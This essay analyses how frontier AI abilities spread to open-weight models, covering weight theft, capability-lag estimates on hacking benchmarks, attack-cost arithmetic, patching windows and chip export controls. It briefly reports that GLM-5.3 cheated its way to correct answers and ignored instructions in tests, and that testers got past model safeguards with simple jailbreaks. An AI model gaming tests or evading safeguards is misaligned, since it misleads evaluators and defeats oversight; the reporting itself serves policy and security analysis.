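A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets all of its abilities, including those that filters hide from customers. The 2024 RAND report that Muffett criticized found 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, such as bribing an employee or planting a flaw in a supplier's software. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 stops amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend, and level 3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 5 should stop the most capable states, even when they make a theft a top priority and spend up to $1 billion on it. RAND thought reaching level 5 would take a company at least five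 years and require help from government security agencies.

The size of the file gives defenders a small advantage. If a company limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, a thief would need about two weeks to copy a file as big as K3. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, though they don't help much against someone who can carry the file out on a hard drive.

The best-known leaks came from outsiders who had been given a model's weights and broke the rules by sharing them, rather than from break-ins. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies were already circulating, and that July Meta published the next version for almost anyone to use. In January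 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older model that the customer had received early.

There seems to be no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. In the closest case, a jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department had indicted in 2024 for taking AI trade secrets. The files he took described Google's chips and data centers and could help someone train a model, but they did not contain one.

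The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. A criminal might publish or sell stolen weights, but a spy agency would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice it or might not disclose it. A stolen model would soon be outdated, and unless the thieves also took the training methods, they would have to steal the next version to keep up.

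### Training a model independently

A company can also train its own model, and people can easily take the knowledge needed to do so with them when they move. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google and Meta before returning to Beijing. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, by contrast, studied in China and reportedly deliberately hired researchers trained there.

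Published methods also help other developers build capable models. Moonshot released a technical report and some of its training software along with K3. Huang claims that one of its techniques halves the cost of training by getting as much out of 20 trillion tokens of data as a company would otherwise get from 40 trillion. Moonshot says K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. If these claims hold up, Moonshot's competitors can now use the same ideas.

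Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Its main example concerns the cost of running models, not training them. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Training costs seem to fall more slowly. Halving the computing power needed for training every eight months cuts the cost a little under threefold a year, and cheaper chips reduce it somewhat further.

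Lower running costs still help new producers, who use existing models to write training data, test ideas and do much of the programming. These producers nevertheless need a large budget. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for V3, released in December 2024, covered only the rental price of the chips for the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

Some groups hope to train large models without a big data center by linking machines in many places over the internet. The main obstacle is communication, since chips in a normal training run exchange data constantly. In a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, and then the sites average their changes. This cut the traffic about 500-fold in DeepMind's experiments.

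Training over the internet has had modest results. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 groups of machines across three continents. K3 has 280 times as many parameters. Epoch AI calculated in late 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier runs, but were growing roughly 20-fold a year while frontier runs grew fivefold. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five years. Catching up would require an enormous number of people to contribute expensive chips. Even Prime Intellect used an easier method for its next big model, INTELLECT-3, which it trained on 512 chips in a single cluster, starting from an open model by Z.ai.

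The leading developers also spread training over several sites, but they own or rent all of the sites and connect them with fast private lines. This lets existing producers build bigger models but does not add new producers.

### Which route matters most, and how many producers there are

Deliberate release now spreads far more capability than the other routes. Nearly everyone who runs a capable model without the leading developers' safeguards uses weights that a developer chose to publish. Theft has made no visible contribution since the early leaks, and training over the internet has produced only small models.

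Independent training probably contributes more than distillation to the production of capable models outside the leading developers. The accused companies needed strong models of their own before Claude's answers could help them much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has a strong incentive to emphasize distillation, wrote in a statement Anthropic published in July that it could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not let them match or pass it. If distillation stopped, the Chinese companies would probably fall further behind but keep releasing models.

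An estimated nine to fourteen companies can train a near-frontier model, if that means a large general model trained from scratch that comes within about a year of the best closed ones. Nine qualify fairly clearly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Amazon, Mistral, MiniMax, Xiaomi and ByteDance are arguable. The range is a judgement, because companies differ in how much they reveal and some may have unreleased models. It is also unclear how many of the Chinese companies would qualify if they had never had access to American models.

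By comparison, London had more than sixty printing houses in 1660. A government could easily list fourteen companies, but no single government has authority over all of them, and the four Chinese companies among the clear cases all publish their models' weights.

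## How many months a developer's safeguards last

Because those four Chinese companies publish their models' weights, a closed model's safeguards limit what people can do only until an open-weight model has the same ability. The capability lag is the time between the first closed model with a given ability and the first open-weight model with it. Researchers measure it by giving both kinds of model the same test, finding the earliest closed model that did as well as the open-weight one, and counting the months between their releases.

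In June 2026, for example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model. On one set of hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released in February, a lag of four months. Open models might take much longer than that to match the closed models of June, if those were a bigger advance.

### AISI's study of July 2026

That comparison comes from AISI, which published its first estimate of the lag in July. AISI used two kinds of test, one of which was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. By AISI's grading, 18 of the tasks need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years' experience in security, 19 need three to ten years and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

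GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. AISI picked these 70 tasks from a set of 96 so it could include older models. When it ran the full set with 20 times as many tokens, the closest matches were the same closed models.

The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The main one, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months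 older and was not among the best hacking models even when new.

AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. In its unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges, and a model that stalls may be bad at long plans rather than at hacking.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

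AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the ranges are easier than most real networks, because nobody watches for intruders and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The results cover only hacking, and AISI warned that they do not predict whether open models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which was among the largest it had seen.

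### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 did not match that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers two tests. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages, and scores how far a model progresses, from triggering a flaw to taking control of the machine. "The Last Ones" is the range AISI had already used.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
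| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken all the way to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the range | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it a way in. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that on the harder of two test sets, K3 made progress but produced no verified solutions.

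Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came much closer to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in August. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 78 percent for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-writing tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The two were about equally good at finding flaws. If Z.ai ran ExploitBench much as the government testers did, its models closed more than half the gap with Mythos 5 in about two months.

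Outside tests support the size of the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

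Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that cheats can score higher than its skill justifies, so testers have to check how it reached its answers.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some organizations instead measure the lag in general ability by combining many tests into one index. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Mozilla also estimated four months in a September 2026 report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, cites outside data that put the gap at four to eight months.

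Epoch has a separate index for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scores as high on it as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate | General ability | Hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months | |
| UK AISI, outside data up to late 2025 | 4 to 8 months | |
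| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 6 months | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's two indexes suggest that open models are further behind closed ones at hacking than at other things. But CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 at hacking. The trend is also unclear, since AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026 while Epoch's general figure rose slightly.

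Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that using one set of benchmarks for models of every period is a mistake, because each benchmark suits only the models of a particular period. A test can't measure how far ahead the best models are if they already get nearly everything right, or if it is too hard for every model.

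The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a strong open model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one, as long as closed models keep improving. AISI measured from release dates, so its figures are near the lag's lowest points, and an average over several months is higher.

The same gap in months can also correspond to a large or a small gap in ability. Epoch's four-month gap corresponded to 8 points on its index. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on that index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). So open models were behind by about as much as Anthropic gained from a single update.

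These figures are too imprecise for planning to the nearest month. Four to seven months is a reasonable guess for hacking, unless closed models make another unusually large jump.

### When an attack becomes affordable

Once a capable open model exists, the safeguards on closed models no longer stop anyone who can afford to run it. People with less money have to wait until running it gets cheaper. A simple formula combines the two delays. Let L be the capability lag in years, C the cost of doing a harmful job with the open model when it first appears, B the amount an attacker can spend, and f the factor by which that cost falls each year. After t years the job costs C/f^t, which reaches B when t = ln(C/B)/ln(f). The safeguards therefore protect against this attacker for

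T = L + ln(C/B)/ln(f) years.

If C is no more than B, the second term is zero and the protection ends as soon as the open model is out.

Suppose a job initially costs $1,000, the attacker has $10, and costs fall 13-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for reaching a fixed benchmark score. The cost would fall to $10 in ln(100)/ln(13) years, or about 21.5 months. Adding a lag of four to seven months gives a little over two years of protection.

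The $1,000 is a realistic figure for one kind of attack. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly that much each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Bogaart and colleagues note that Firefox has more than 200 million users, so a criminal could easily earn back $1,000 and would have no reason to wait 21 months.

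For many hacking tasks the second term is zero even for someone with $10.

| Job | Cost at first (C) | Extra wait with $10 | Extra wait with $100 | Extra wait with $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short task, V4-Pro | $0.28 | None | None | None |
| Short task, GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | None | None | None |
| One run on the range, GLM-5.2 | $46 | 7 months | None | None |
| Attack on one Firefox release, GLM-5.3 | About $1,000 | 21.5 months | 11 months | None |

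The first three rows use AISI's prices for these models. The short tasks are ones the model solved every time, but a run on the range might fail, so C should be the cost of a success. If a run costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, as with K3, each success costs about $500, and the person with $10 has to wait about 18 months instead of 7.

The result depends heavily on f. If costs fell only threefold a year, the wait in the first example would be more than four years. The cost of a real attack could fall faster or slower than the cost of a benchmark score.

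The price per token leaves out the cost of private machines, which a careful attacker would want in order to avoid any cloud company's filters. At $3 an hour each, the 64 accelerators needed for K3 would cost about $190 an hour, however small the job. Attackers also need some skill, though less as models get better at working alone.

The formula assumes that nobody gets past the closed model's safeguards in the meantime. UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, though this has become harder. For some types of harmful request, the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the earlier one. A wealthy state might also steal a model or train its own, so its lag could be shorter than the lag for open models.

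By the tests used for the historical controls, the lag is roughly how long safeguards can hold against a determined actor. The second term is how much longer they hold against ordinary users. For hacking, that extra time is often too short to matter.

### Applying the lag to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not release it commercially. The same day, it launched Project Glasswing to let selected organizations use the model for defense (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). With AISI's lag of four to seven months, an open model would match Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November 2026. The older lag of six to ten months would put the date between October 2026 and February 2027.

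Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete attacks without human help. They also got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

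Anthropic gains commercially if customers and governments distrust open models. But the Firefox attacks are independent evidence that GLM-5.3 can do this kind of work, and Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate how quickly a competitor had caught up.

A model can share some of another's abilities without being as good. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at writing attacks, even by Z.ai's figures, though Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and presumably better. Barry's estimate of six to seven months could support either answer on whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, depending on the date used. Counting back from the estimate's publication in October gives March or April, around when Mythos Preview appeared, but counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, when the best hacking models were much weaker.

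The prediction was therefore accurate for the first open model that could build complete attacks, which arrived near the early end of the range. It may have been too short for an open model as reliable as Mythos Preview. If neither GLM-5.3 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November, is that reliable, eight months had passed by early December without an open model clearly matching Mythos Preview.

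### What defenders can do in the meantime

The preparation window is the part of the lag that defenders can use to reduce the harm. It starts when they get access to the new ability and can end well before an open model appears, because a fix has to reach users before it protects them.

The organizations in Project Glasswing could use the window immediately, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But after someone reports a flaw, the program's maintainers, who are often just a few volunteers, have to confirm it, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything else and release it. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the new version.

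Just installing fixes can take up much of the lag. Verizon's 2024 survey of data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were already using. The planned release of GLM-5.3's weights came 143 days after Glasswing began. At Verizon's rate, a fix issued around 4 July would have been installed by only half of the organizations that needed it before the weights came out.

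Some users never install a security fix. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry would exploit. Two months later, the attack infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's public hospital trusts.

Fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix is visible there before the updated browser reaches users. An attacker can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, as GLM-5.3 did in Lee's test. The thousands of fixes to public code from a program like Glasswing therefore also give attackers hints about how to target anyone who hasn't updated. In April, Chmura predicted more attacks on flaws that are known but not yet fixed everywhere.

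Companies can shorten the gap by releasing security fixes as soon as they are written and installing them automatically. This is easier for a browser than for a power station, where engineers may need to shut down equipment and test each change. Four months could therefore be plenty of time to patch a browser but far too little to patch a power station's software.

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University, made the general case for this approach in a 2025 essay, before Mythos Preview existed. She expected falling costs to make any attempt to contain dangerous AI abilities fail. But an ability usually becomes widely available only some time after the first model has it. She called this period an "adaptation buffer" and wanted governments to use it to make society harder to harm.

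Biology probably needs a much longer buffer than software. Once a software fix exists, a company can copy it to millions of machines for almost nothing, but a vaccine has to be manufactured, transported and injected one dose at a time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and large countries first approved a thoroughly tested vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Better ventilation, stockpiles of protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA could help against many diseases, but they take years to put in place.

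AI models can already help with some of the relevant laboratory work. UK AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol (step-by-step lab instructions) for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. It first saw models produce workable protocols in late 2024. If open models trail frontier models by four to eight months in biology, as AISI estimates they do in general, they could produce such protocols by around the middle of 2025.

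To cause an epidemic, someone with a workable protocol still has to get the materials and carry out difficult work by hand. This gives defenders some protection that they don't have against hacking, where a model can carry out the attack itself. But this protection doesn't come from the developers' safeguards, and delaying a model's release by a few months does little to strengthen it.

### Whether open models help defenders as much as attackers

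Measuring the defenders' advantage by the lag assumes that it ends when an open model arrives. Supporters of open models object that defenders get the model too. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 against an intruder after closed models had refused to help. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models for finding flaws in code, according to The Next Web. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and its co-founder Tang Jie described GLM-5.3 as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA, a news site on Asian technology.

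Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files until they pay, can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. He thinks the industry should not publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities.

Both are right about some defenders. A software company with good engineers can run an open model on its code every night and fix the flaws the model finds before release. The company also knows the code better than an attacker does. The hospital mostly runs software and equipment made by other companies, so knowing about a flaw doesn't help much until the maker supplies a fix.

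Much of the dispute is about who already has access to the closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models best able to exploit security flaws. A large bank gains little from the open GLM-5.3 because it can register and use a better closed model, while a criminal gang, which can't register, gains a lot. By this reasoning, publishing a model's weights helps attackers more than defenders during the months when closed models are clearly ahead.

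The reasoning is weaker for defenders who can't use closed models or don't want to. A small company may not qualify for access, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. A hospital investigating a break-in may not want to send patients' records to an outside company. For these defenders, an open model may be the only good one available. Wider registration for closed models would help the small company, but not the hospital or defenders in China. Fasano and colleagues, who are very critical of Z.ai's release, acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders.

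An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, treats whether to publish as a largely settled question. It argues that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desk at home. It says they should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into protecting government and private computer systems. But guardrails provide some of the time for that work, so giving up on them early would make it harder to finish.

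So far there is little sign of a surge in successful attacks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to Epoch data from early October showing that the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. This is mildly good news about closed models with safeguards. It is much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, because that model had been available for only about a month and victims often take months to discover a break-in.

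## Controlling chips and other scarce inputs

The companies that train capable open models depend on chips that very few factories can make. Limiting the supply of these chips could slow the arrival of such models and give defenders more time to prepare. Chips are also the main reason to doubt the argument that AI safeguards must fail as the encryption rules did, since that argument is based on the assumption that running or altering a model requires nothing an authority could withhold.

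### Who makes the chips, and how many a model needs

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the accelerators that train and run large models, and AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the others. All of them rely mainly on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines TSMC uses to print its finest circuits. The United States can regulate much of this chain because its export rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

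China has its own designers and factories, but they are behind. They have also done better than American officials expected. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from a Washington think tank, recounts that in September 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made in China. The controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometers. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced circuits.)

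*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments can track AI chips because they are expensive and specialized, and because developing a frontier model takes thousands of them. The biggest clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips. Training Kimi K3 took a thousand or more, while Moonshot recommends 64 or more for running it.

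A limit on training slows new producers and existing ones that want to build something better. It doesn't restrict K3, which anyone can already download. A limit on running models could restrict K3 too, since the weights are useless without machines to load them on. The proposed treaty would ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, and K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so most people who wanted to run K3 would have to use a monitored facility. The limit would not affect models small enough for a home computer.

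### The American chip rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the chip controls. It also ran the encryption controls from late 1996, when it had a different name. Its chip rules have changed direction several times.

| Date | Change | China's access to chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | Reduced |
| November 2023 | Stricter technical limits, and licences for Chinese-owned companies in any country | Reduced |
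| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced | Unchanged |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 | Increased |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies, and for shipments to five more countries | Reduced |

The 2022 rules set limits on each chip's performance. According to CSIS, officials underestimated how much a company could do with a large number of weaker chips.

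In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips like the H200 to China and began considering each application case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters must certify that there is enough supply for American buyers, have the chips tested in the United States by a third party, and check who will use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that these sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which helps it build better frontier models.

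Companies headquartered in China also need licences to install chips outside China. Some lawyers had wondered whether this rule survived the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in a data center that somebody else owned, and K3 drew officials' attention to how common this was. By August a US agency was mapping these rentals (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

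### The rule on data centers abroad

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions by using computers in third countries.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, and that connected data centers that share work count as one. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after it has received the chips. Data centers that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence.

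A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,824 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have around 36,000 units each.

A cluster big enough to train a model like K3 would probably exceed the threshold, but 64 B200s, enough to run one copy of K3, are less than a fifth of it. The rule also covers only customers headquartered in the listed countries, so a company in Brazil or France that downloads K3 and rents machines to run it is unaffected. The rule therefore mostly limits training, though it could also make it harder for Moonshot to serve large numbers of its own customers from data centers abroad.

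A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies is also exempt.

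BIS attached its conditions to the chips because its power over computing services is less certain. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to resolve that uncertainty. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the act would let BIS directly regulate remote use through the internet or a cloud service.

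Congress is also considering three other bills as part of the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, covered the proposal in July:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment.
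- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether they have been diverted.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December. Politico considered this significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

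### Do the controls slow anyone down?

Smuggling has clearly weakened the controls, but the extent is unclear. Gomes writes that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s in about eight months. At roughly $31,000 per chip, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to train a large model.

The total may be far bigger. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They find at least $11 billion worth for 2026 in public trade statistics alone. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.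 The researchers infer that many are AI servers from the average price of those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia, which is around $400,000. The inference is reasonable but indirect, and their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this kind of data.

Chinese developers built K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro while the controls were in force. If they trained these models largely on American chips that they rented, bought legally or smuggled, their success shows that the controls leaked, but it is little evidence of what they could do without the chips. Moonshot behaves as though it needs them. In July it was reportedly looking for more Blackwell chips to train Kimi K4, a much larger model (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

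Moonshot's own forecast is the best evidence that chips matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say the company usually leaves six months between major releases but expects a gap of 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies have got better at blocking distillation. The new rule could delay the release into 2027.

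These sources are anonymous, and the forecast for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of access that has not happened. Z.ai also found a partial substitute within days of the rule taking effect. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like one three or four times its size.

Even if Moonshot's forecast is right, the effect on the capability lag could be modest. Suppose Moonshot were the only developer of strong open models, and each new one trailed the closed models by five months at release. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from five months to 11 before the next release, averaging eight. With a release every 12 months, it would grow to 17 and average 11. Doubling the interval would add three months to the average lag, or more if each new model also started further behind. In practice, other developers would fill some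 of the gaps with their own releases, unless they lost their chips too.

The November rule has had some quick effects. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related projects. Data centers with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. The rent for one of Nvidia's newest chips fell 7 percent in under a month, to $7.19 an hour, according to an index quoted in The Business Times. The rule required licences, but companies stopped shipping altogether. This kind of overreaction makes controls on producers powerful as long as the producers have something to lose.

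In the July statement that Anthropic published, Dario Amodei called chip controls the most efficient way to keep authoritarian governments from building more powerful models than the United States. He thought they would help only indirectly against criminals who misuse AI, by slowing the training of models that US law can't reach. This distinction is sensible, because a government that wants to stay ahead needs only to slow its rival, while chip controls stop helping to prevent a particular kind of cyberattack once one sufficiently capable model is public. Controls on Chinese competitors also suit Anthropic commercially.

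Controls also encourage China to make better chips of its own, much as American control of GPS led other countries to build their own navigation satellites. Developing them might take China many years because ASML's machines are hard to replace, but the American advantage would probably be difficult to recover afterward.

### Chips that report on themselves

Customs officers can inspect chips only while they are in transit. Hardware attestation is a way to check a chip remotely after that, using proof that the chip generates about itself.

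The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. On request, the chip uses the key to sign a short statement of details such as its identity and the version of the software that controls it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing a valid signature requires the secret key.

Nvidia's recent data-center chips already have a feature that lets a customer, such as a bank, confirm that a chip it rents from a cloud company is genuine and is keeping the customer's data hidden from that company. Nvidia did not design the feature to tell governments what customers are doing.

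In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software to help owners locate their chips. One way to locate a chip is to time its replies to a trusted server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the server gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds of its request, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. That could show that a chip was not in Beijing, but not which building it was in.

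Proposals for chips that limit what they run are much less developed. Gomes favors flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design that would enforce rules in the hardware itself. Chips could log training runs or cap the computing power available to unverified jobs. Such a cap might in principle restrict the use of a model whose weights are already public. But the chip would need to distinguish dangerous uses from ordinary ones, and the arithmetic can look identical for both. Under the proposed treaty, members would still have to develop tamper-resistant limits on chips and would rely at first on inspectors with physical access.

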